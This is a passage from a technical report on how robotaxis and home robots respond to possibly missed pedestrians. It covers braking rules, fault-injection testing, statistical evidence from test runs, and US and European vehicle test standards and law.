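False stops can also cause rear-end crashes. Suppose a human driver follows one second behind a robotaxi at 25 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared, the human hits the robotaxi at about 20 mph. If the robotaxi slows at 3 metres per second squared, the human can stop in time. Slowing early and gently therefore carries much less risk of a rear-end crash than a late emergency stop. When a person is probably in the path, the car should still brake as hard as it needs to, because a car's body and seat belts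 protect the people in a rear-end crash, while the pedestrian has no such protection.

Better judgement can reduce both false stops and danger. In 200 simulated cases, Pu and colleagues' system had a false alarm rate of 2.8%, compared with 7.4% for a simple braking rule, and 33 conflicts, compared with 124. Even at 2.8%, a car that met 200 pedestrians a day would brake unnecessarily five or six times. The system also avoided some braking by predicting that people would yield, but on real video it wrongly predicted this for 2 of the 12 pedestrians who did not yield.

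Remote workers can help decide whether a stopped car should move. At Cruise they connected within five seconds, but by then the car had been moving again for about three seconds. A rule that made the car wait for them would probably have prevented the dragging.

Such a rule needs enough workers. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks for help once every ten hours and each request takes two minutes, three or four workers are busy on average. But if something unusual stops 500 cars at once, ten workers would need 100 minutes to clear the queue. A company can reduce the delay by letting a car move on its own when its sensors confirm that the path is clear and that no contact has occurred. After a possible collision, keeping the car still until someone has looked is worth blocking a lane.

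The workers also need the right information and instructions. Cruise's car first sent a three-second video that showed only the collision. A longer video, sent three minutes later, still didn't show the dragging. A bystander called emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

### A sample rule for a car

This rule is for a robotaxi on dry streets with speed limits up to 25 mph. The numbers are examples that a developer would have to justify.

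| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger for slowing | Something hides a space from which a person could step into the car's path |
| Trigger for braking | The chance of a person in the path exceeds 0.2%, an unidentified solid object is in or moving towards the path, or a tracked person disappears in open view |
| Action | For a hidden space, move over if there is room and slow at no more than 2 m/s² to the sightline cap before reaching it. Otherwise, brake as gently as will stop the car 2 metres short, and as hard as necessary |
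| Time limit | The brakes take hold within 0.3 seconds of the first sensor reading that meets a braking trigger |
| Exit | The hidden or uncertain space has been visibly empty for one second, and the car can account for everyone it was tracking |
| Exit after possible contact | The car stays still until a person has checked all sides and underneath, by camera or at the scene. If nobody answers, it keeps waiting and alerts emergency services |
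| Allowed false stops | At most one per 1,000 miles that is harder than 3 m/s², with gentler slowing reported separately |

To calculate the chance that a person is present, the software should use the calibration results for whichever group gives the highest probability. For the sightline cap, the car assumes a child running at 10 km/h near schools, playgrounds and stopped buses, and a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h elsewhere. This leaves a risk to children who run out on other streets, and the developer should say so publicly. Assuming a running child everywhere would be safer but would often slow the car to walking pace or less beside parked vans.

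The limit on false stops, like the braking threshold, comes from how much worse a hit is than a false stop. If the fallback prevents one hit per million miles, and a hit is as bad as 1,000 false stops, up to one false stop per 1,000 miles is worth accepting. The developer must not meet the limit by delaying the brakes, the way Uber did.

### A sample rule for a home robot

A home robot should stop before a person reaches it. Suppose a wheeled robot with arms moves at 0.4 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.6 seconds and 16 centimetres to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that Graubohm and colleagues took from the machine-safety standard ISO 13855, covers 96 centimetres. Together these distances come to about 1.1 metres, so the robot must start to react when the person is at least that far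 away. For a child running at 10 km/h, the distance is 1.8 metres, which the rule rounds up to 2 metres.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Anything that is not on the robot's map of the room comes within 2 metres, the robot touches something unexpected, or something blocks a camera |
| Action | Stop the wheels and arms, keep hold of anything being carried, and give way if pushed. Do not reverse |
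| Time limit | All movement ends within 0.6 seconds, and the robot stops pushing within 0.1 seconds of contact |
| Exit | The space within 2 metres, including the floor, has been clear for three seconds. If an object is still there but has not moved for three seconds, the robot may pass at 0.1 m/s with its arms still, at least half a metre away |
| Exit after contact | An adult in the room restarts the robot |
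| Allowed false stops | At most two per hour of work |

The robot treats both a crawling baby and a cushion as a person, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. It still has to detect that something is there, so the developer must make sure its sensors cover the floor on every side. A two-legged robot could fall if it stopped in mid-step, so its rule would need to let it put both feet down first, with a longer trigger distance to allow for the time and space this takes.

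## Testing the fallback

A developer can test a fallback in stages, starting with those that endanger nobody: plan a matrix of test conditions, run it in simulation, add deliberate faults, repeat part of it on a track with dummies, drive on public roads with a human supervisor, and monitor the cars after launch. The developer should freeze the software version and write down the pass criteria before starting. If someone changes the confidence threshold halfway through, the earlier and later results come from effectively different systems.

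### The test matrix

The matrix lists what could affect whether the car detects and avoids someone. This example is for a robotaxi on slow streets:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Person | Toddler, seven-year-old, adult, wheelchair user, adult with a walker, blind adult with a cane |
| Posture and movement | Walking pace, running pace, still, crouching, lying down, moving backward |
| Clothing | Dark, light, reflective strips, long robe, bulky costume |
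| Lighting | Daylight, low sun, street lights, headlights only |
| What hides the person | Nothing, a parked car, a parked van, other people |
| Car's speed | 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 mph |

This gives 14,400 combinations, minus some that make no sense, such as a crouching wheelchair user. Running them all on a track at ten minutes each would take 100 days of nonstop testing. Testers can instead choose a set in which every pair of values appears at least once. This takes at least 36 runs, because there are 36 pairs of person and posture, and software can usually find a set that is not much larger. It should expose a car that fails for all children in the dark. It could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a crouching child in a costume at night, so testers should add the most worrying combinations by hand.

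*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes how Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, tested four cars. Some cars that did well in the standard test did much worse when testers put traffic cones along the road or partly hid the pedestrian. Changes in the pedestrian's speed, direction or starting point often had an even larger effect.

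Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives exact measurements that a developer could copy for changes like these. In one layout, a child walks out between two parked vehicles. In another, the larger of two parked vehicles is nearest the child's path instead of the smaller one. At night, a stopped car in the next lane shines its headlights towards the test car.

Each scene with a person also needs a matching scene without one, showing the same street with a bin, a poster, some steam or nothing at all. Without the matching scenes, the tests can't measure false stops.

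### Simulation

A simulator can run every combination many times, with small changes in timing. The simplest kind gives the planner a list of objects and their positions, without images. It runs quickly and shows whether the fallback rule works when the car receives that information. A more detailed kind generates camera images and lidar points, so it also tests the detector, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated people are.

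Developers can check a simulator the way Euro NCAP checks carmakers' predictions. Under the *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the manufacturer first predicts how its car will perform at each combination of speed and impact point. The prediction can come from simulation or be the manufacturer's own claim. Euro NCAP then picks a few combinations at random and tests them on a track. A robotaxi company could likewise record its simulated stopping distances, then have someone outside the software team pick 50 combinations at random to repeat on a track with dummies. If the track results differ much from the predictions, the simulated results for the other combinations are also unreliable.

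### Deliberate faults

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Ordinary tests rarely trigger the fallback, because the detector usually finds the dummy. Fault injection shows whether the car stays safe when perception fails.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of people in the test conditions, and the car hits half of the people the detector misses. The car then hits someone in 0.5% of ordinary runs, and there is a 22% chance that 300 runs will include no hits. If testers delete the detections in every run, about half of the runs end in a hit, and testers see the problem within minutes. Finding it matters because the miss rate may be much higher in service. If the detector misses 26% of the children on an unfamiliar street, the car will hit 13% of them.

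| Fault | What the tester does | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted detections | Removes the person from the detector's output for part or all of the approach | Respond to the unidentified solid object or the vanished track |
| Delayed tracks | Holds back the person's position by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds | Recognise that the data is old and slow down |
| Swapped classes | Changes the label from person to vehicle, bicycle or unknown object, several times | Keep the person's earlier positions and brake as usual |
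| Wrong position | Moves the person half a metre sideways | Leave enough room to pass safely anyway |
| Invented person | Adds a brief detection where nobody is | Stay within the limit on false stops |
| Misread collision | Reports contact with a person as a scrape along the side | Stay still until someone has checked |

The swapped-class test would probably have exposed the tracking flaw in Uber's software before the Tempe crash, but a test with a dummy that the detector labelled correctly throughout would not have.

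The result depends on where in the system the tester deletes the person. If the tester removes only the detector's output, a separate lidar check should still find a solid object. If the tester removes the lidar points too, nothing on the car can sense the person, and only the speed cap for hidden spaces can help. The car may not be able to avoid contact in that test, but it should be moving slowly.

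The length of the deletion matters too. Suppose someone is standing in the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, which needs 12.3 metres to stop:

| Detections deleted for | Result if nothing else slows the car |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Stops 12 metres short |
| 1 second | Stops 6.5 metres short |
| 1.5 seconds | Stops 1 metre short |
| 2 seconds | Hits the person at 18 mph |

When testing the fallback, the gaps in detection should last at least as long as the longest runs of misses in recorded video, measured separately for each group. If the detector loses some children for two seconds but adults for only half a second, the tests with child dummies need gaps of at least two seconds. A developer who tried only half-second gaps would conclude that the car handles missed detections well without having tested the longer gaps that occur with children.

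Deleting images at random is too easy a test. If a tester removes 26% of a child's detections independently, the chance that any given nine in a row disappear is about one in 180,000. A tracker that drops people after nine consecutive misses would almost never drop the child in this test, but it might often drop real children, because their missed detections come in runs.

Fault injection can't show how often the detector fails, so an assessor needs the miss rates too. It also covers only the faults someone thought to try. A good way to extend the list is to add a fault for every serious crash in the industry and for each of the developer's own near misses.

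### Track tests with dummies

Track tests use soft dummies on moving platforms. A dummy must resemble a person to every sensor on the car. If it reflects less radar than a human body, the car may detect it less reliably than it would detect a person. Testers can check the resemblance by having volunteers of different ages and sizes move around a parked car and comparing the detector's scores for the volunteers and the dummy.

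Standard pedestrian dummies come in adult and child sizes. To test for wheelchair users, a developer can seat a dummy in a real wheelchair on a platform. The developer should send it across the road backward as well as forward.

The test should continue after the car stops. In Euro NCAP's crossing tests, a run ends when the car stops, the car touches the dummy, or the dummy is no longer in the car's path. But Cruise's car dragged a woman after stopping, and Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on. One test of the exit condition could have the dummy pause in front of the car for ten seconds before moving again. Another could leave the dummy lying beside a front wheel, where the car's body blocks much of the lidar's view.

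Testers should also count every run. If a car falls short of its predicted result in a basic test, Euro NCAP allows two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. These retries are reasonable for a consumer rating, since one bad run may be a fluke, but they can hide intermittent failures. A car that fails one run in five would pass 93% of the time.

### Supervised road trials

In trials on public roads, a trained driver sits ready to take over. These trials do not reliably measure how often the car would hit people, because collisions are rare and the driver should prevent them. After each takeover, engineers can replay the recording in simulation to estimate what the car would have done.

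Road trials are much better at measuring false stops, because streets contain far more posters, drifting leaves and clouds of steam than a test track. The sample rule for a car allows at most one hard false stop per 1,000 miles. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that limit, a company needs this much driving:

| Hard false stops observed | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
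| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

Safety operators also need supervision. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking down for much of the car's final approach to the pedestrian. A camera that detects this and immediately sounds an alarm costs little. The company should start testing on slow, quiet streets and add school routes only after the car has met its criteria elsewhere.

### Monitoring in service

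After launch, the company should keep tracking the same measures for each group as it did in the trials: hard braking per thousand encounters, the distance at which the car first detected people, and the misses that reviewers find in recorded video. It should also state in advance what would make it stop or restrict the service. Otherwise, managers will make the decision under commercial pressure on the day something goes wrong.

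| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A car moves after possible contact with a person, before anyone has checked | Stops the whole fleet |
| A car hits someone it had room to avoid | Stops driving on that type of road until it has found and fixed the cause |
| A fault continues after an update meant to fix it | Keeps cars away from places where the fault is dangerous |
| Hard braking for children or mobility-aid users rises above a stated rate | Lowers speeds until the rate falls |
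| False stops exceed the limit | Investigates, and repeats the fault tests before raising any threshold |

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company updated their software. The rule on failed updates would then have taken the cars off routes used by school buses.

Statistics can separate real changes from chance when events are common. If a fleet drives 50,000 miles a day, one false stop per 1,000 miles means about 50 a day. Chance alone would push the count to 70 or higher on fewer than one day in 200, so a count of 70 is worth investigating. For collisions, the company should act after a single event, since waiting for a statistically significant number would mean waiting for more people to be hurt.

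Every software update can reintroduce an old fault, so the company should rerun the full set of fault tests in simulation before each release.

### Judging harm and false stops together

The same software, with the same thresholds, must meet both a limit on how often the car hits people and a limit on how often it stops for nothing. Otherwise a developer could meet the first limit with a car that never moves, or the second with a car that ignores uncertain detections.

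| Stage | Limit on harm | Limit on false stops |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and fault injection | No contact where the car had room to stop, and otherwise no faster an impact than full compliance with the rule would give | Hard braking in at most 1% of scenes without a person |
| Track | The same, and no movement after contact | The same |
| Supervised road trials | No takeover in which replay shows that the car would have hit someone it had room to avoid | At most one hard false stop per 1,000 miles |

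These numbers are examples. The limits on harm should apply separately to each group of people and each kind of fault. Developers shouldn't combine harm and false stops into a single score, because a system could then offset hitting a dummy by making few false stops.

The phrase "where the car had room to stop" needs a definition, or a developer could excuse any failure as unavoidable. The tester can calculate the room needed from the stopping-distance formula, using the speed the fallback rule allowed at that point rather than the car's actual speed. A car that drove too fast past a parked van should fail, even if it braked perfectly.

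### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the fallback works in all of 300 test runs, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires 3,000 runs without a failure. With one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the 1% claim would require roughly 470 runs. The tester must choose the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good enough will reach a false conclusion more than 5% of the time. If the developer changes the software to fix a failure, the count starts again from zero.

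A 1% failure rate can be acceptable in fault-injection tests, where perception has already failed, though it would be far too high across all encounters with pedestrians. If perception fails in less than 1% of encounters, and the car then hits someone less than 1% of the time, it hits someone in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. If each bound has 95% confidence, the combined bound has at least 90%. The calculation holds only if the injected faults resemble real ones. One hit in 10,000 encounters is still too many for a large fleet, so the company would need far more runs, which only simulation can supply.

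#### One dummy is not 300 children

The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated runs with one dummy are not independent evidence about children. Suppose a fallback always works for 90% of children and always fails for the other 10%, perhaps because they are too short for the lidar check. A tester who buys one child dummy has a 90% chance of choosing a size for which the fallback works. All 300 runs will then succeed, and the tester will conclude that the failure rate is below 1% when it is 10%.

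Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information repeated measurements contain:

effective runs = total runs ÷ [1 + (runs per dummy − 1) × correlation]

The correlation is 0 if runs with the same dummy are no more alike than runs with different ones, and 1 if a dummy always gives the same result. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 clean runs have very different meanings depending on how many dummies the tester used:

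| Child dummies | Runs with each | Effective runs | Approximate upper bound on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 10 | 55 | 5% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |

Building 300 child dummies is impractical, but a developer can record several hundred real children around parked cars, with their parents' consent, and insert the recordings into simulated encounters. The developer then uses the track tests to check whether the simulation predicts braking correctly. The same reasoning applies to wheelchairs and costumes, and also to places, since 300 runs at one crossing are weak evidence about other crossings.

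### The US emergency-braking rule

Official vehicle tests mostly cover automatic emergency braking in cars with human drivers. They are still useful for their dummies and test layouts, and for showing what regulators consider important.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which most manufacturers must meet by September 1, 2029. Cars must avoid touching a pedestrian dummy in a series of tests. Some of the tests take place in the dark, when 77% of US pedestrian deaths occur. NHTSA estimated that the whole rule, which also covers collisions with other vehicles, would save at least 362 lives a year.

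One test, run only in daylight, uses a child dummy that comes out from behind parked vehicles. In November 2024, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in that test.

The rule also tests for false braking by having the car drive over a steel plate and, separately, between two parked cars. Testing for false braking is a good principle, but neither test includes posters or postboxes, which a detector might mistake for a person.

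The deadline may move. In April 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) said that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers uncertain. NHTSA gave the public 60 days to comment on the two-year delay it proposed in November, and asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. The legal date remains 2029 until the agency makes the delay final. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

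### Euro NCAP's 2026 tests

Euro NCAP tests cars with a child dummy that comes out from behind two parked vehicles, by day and by night, at car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph). This scenario is worth 2.5 of the 10 points available for pedestrians in the frontal-collision tests. It has 18 combinations of speed and impact point by day and 18 by night, and the laboratory normally runs five from each set. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) defines the same adult and child dummies.

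The protocol describes the child as running, but the dummy moves at only 5 km/h. An optional variation raises this to 8 km/h, but the car then needs only to score above the lowest of five grades. A child running at 10 km/h would give the car less time to react than the dummy does at either speed.

Euro NCAP now gives cars some credit for coping with pedestrians of different types and appearance, but it relies on evidence from manufacturers and doesn't routinely test this on the track. In its *Field Data Template* (2026), Euro NCAP asks for at least three video clips, of three to five seconds each, showing that the system classified such pedestrians. The template also has spaces for detection and false-braking rates but sets no minimum standard for them, because its purpose is to check whether the manufacturer made a reasonable effort to validate the system.

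Three clips chosen by the manufacturer can show that the system sometimes recognises someone in unusual clothing, but not how often it fails. The incentive is also small, because the credit for appearance under the scoring formula totals about 0.11 of the 10 pedestrian points. Track tests of appearance are feasible, since Palao and colleagues report that Euro NCAP tried a high-visibility jacket, a dark dress and a dummy with motionless legs in its research.

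Euro NCAP considers false stops. If a car travelling at 40 km/h or more cuts its speed by more than 35 km/h in a test, the manufacturer must provide a dossier showing that the system rarely brakes unnecessarily in real driving. Euro NCAP may then run its own checks.

### What the official tests leave out

IIHS, the insurers' research body, also uses a child dummy in its daytime test. In 2019, AAA tested four cars at 20 mph with a child dummy that came out from between parked cars. The cars hit it in 89% of runs.

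| Test | Child dummy | Wheelchair user | Darker skin | Varied clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Standard 127 | Yes, by day | No | Not required | No |
| Euro NCAP 2026 | Yes, by day and night | No | Not required | Manufacturer's own evidence only |
| IIHS ratings | Yes, by day | No | Not required | No, only in separate research |
| AAA, 2025 | No | No | Not required | Yes, high-visibility clothing |

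In comments to NHTSA in 2022, the CCD Transportation Task Force, a US coalition of disability organisations, recommended adding dummies seated in wheelchairs, shorter adult dummies and dummies with darker skin. A wheelchair dummy would be the most valuable addition, because there is little evidence on whether cars detect wheelchair users. Changing the skin tone of a clothed dummy would cost little but would probably affect the results less.

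None of these programmes deletes a detection or swaps a label in the car's software. Palao and colleagues say Euro NCAP judges only behaviour it can observe from outside, which keeps the tests fair to cars with different sensors. Injecting such faults requires access to the software, so an outside assessor needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

### Safety cases and the law

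Standards and laws for automated driving systems rely less on fixed tests and more on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, describes what the argument must cover. Its principal author was Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash. The standard doesn't set a maximum miss rate or a minimum number of test runs, so two companies can conform with very different evidence. It does require each company to choose measurable indicators and use them after launch to check whether the assumptions in its safety case still hold.

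ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a child in a costume. A failed camera falls under ISO 26262 instead. Under ISO 21448, developers must look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, reduce the risk in hazardous scenarios they know about, and search for ones they don't. The test matrix mainly covers the known scenarios, while road trials and monitoring can reveal unknown ones.

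Under the United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, as drafted in early 2026, authorities would audit how a company manages safety, assess its safety case and test the vehicle on a track and on the road. The company would also have to monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems. An assessor should check whether the regulation applies in the country concerned, and from what date.

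Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for investigating authorised vehicles in use and for suspending or withdrawing their authorisation. Companies can commit a crime by withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false safety information. The government has planned to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

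A self-driving fleet can injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers overall while injuring more in one group. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians over a certain distance, including two wheelchair users, and a self-driving fleet injures 50 over the same distance, including six wheelchair users. The Act's safety level doesn't set separate figures for children or disabled people, so regulators would need to ask for results by group to notice the increase.

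### Evidence an assessor should ask for

- The written fallback rule, and the software version behind each result.
- The full test matrix, including the combinations the developer left out and why.
- Miss rates and the longest runs of missed detections for each group.
- All fault-injection results, with evidence that the injected gaps were as long as real ones.
- Hits and false stops from the same software and settings, with the number of different people, dummies and places tested.
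- Track results for combinations that someone outside the development team chose at random, beside the simulator's predictions.
- Tests of when the car moves again after stopping, and after contact.
- The stated grounds for stopping the fleet, who has the authority to stop it, and what happened each time a limit was exceeded.
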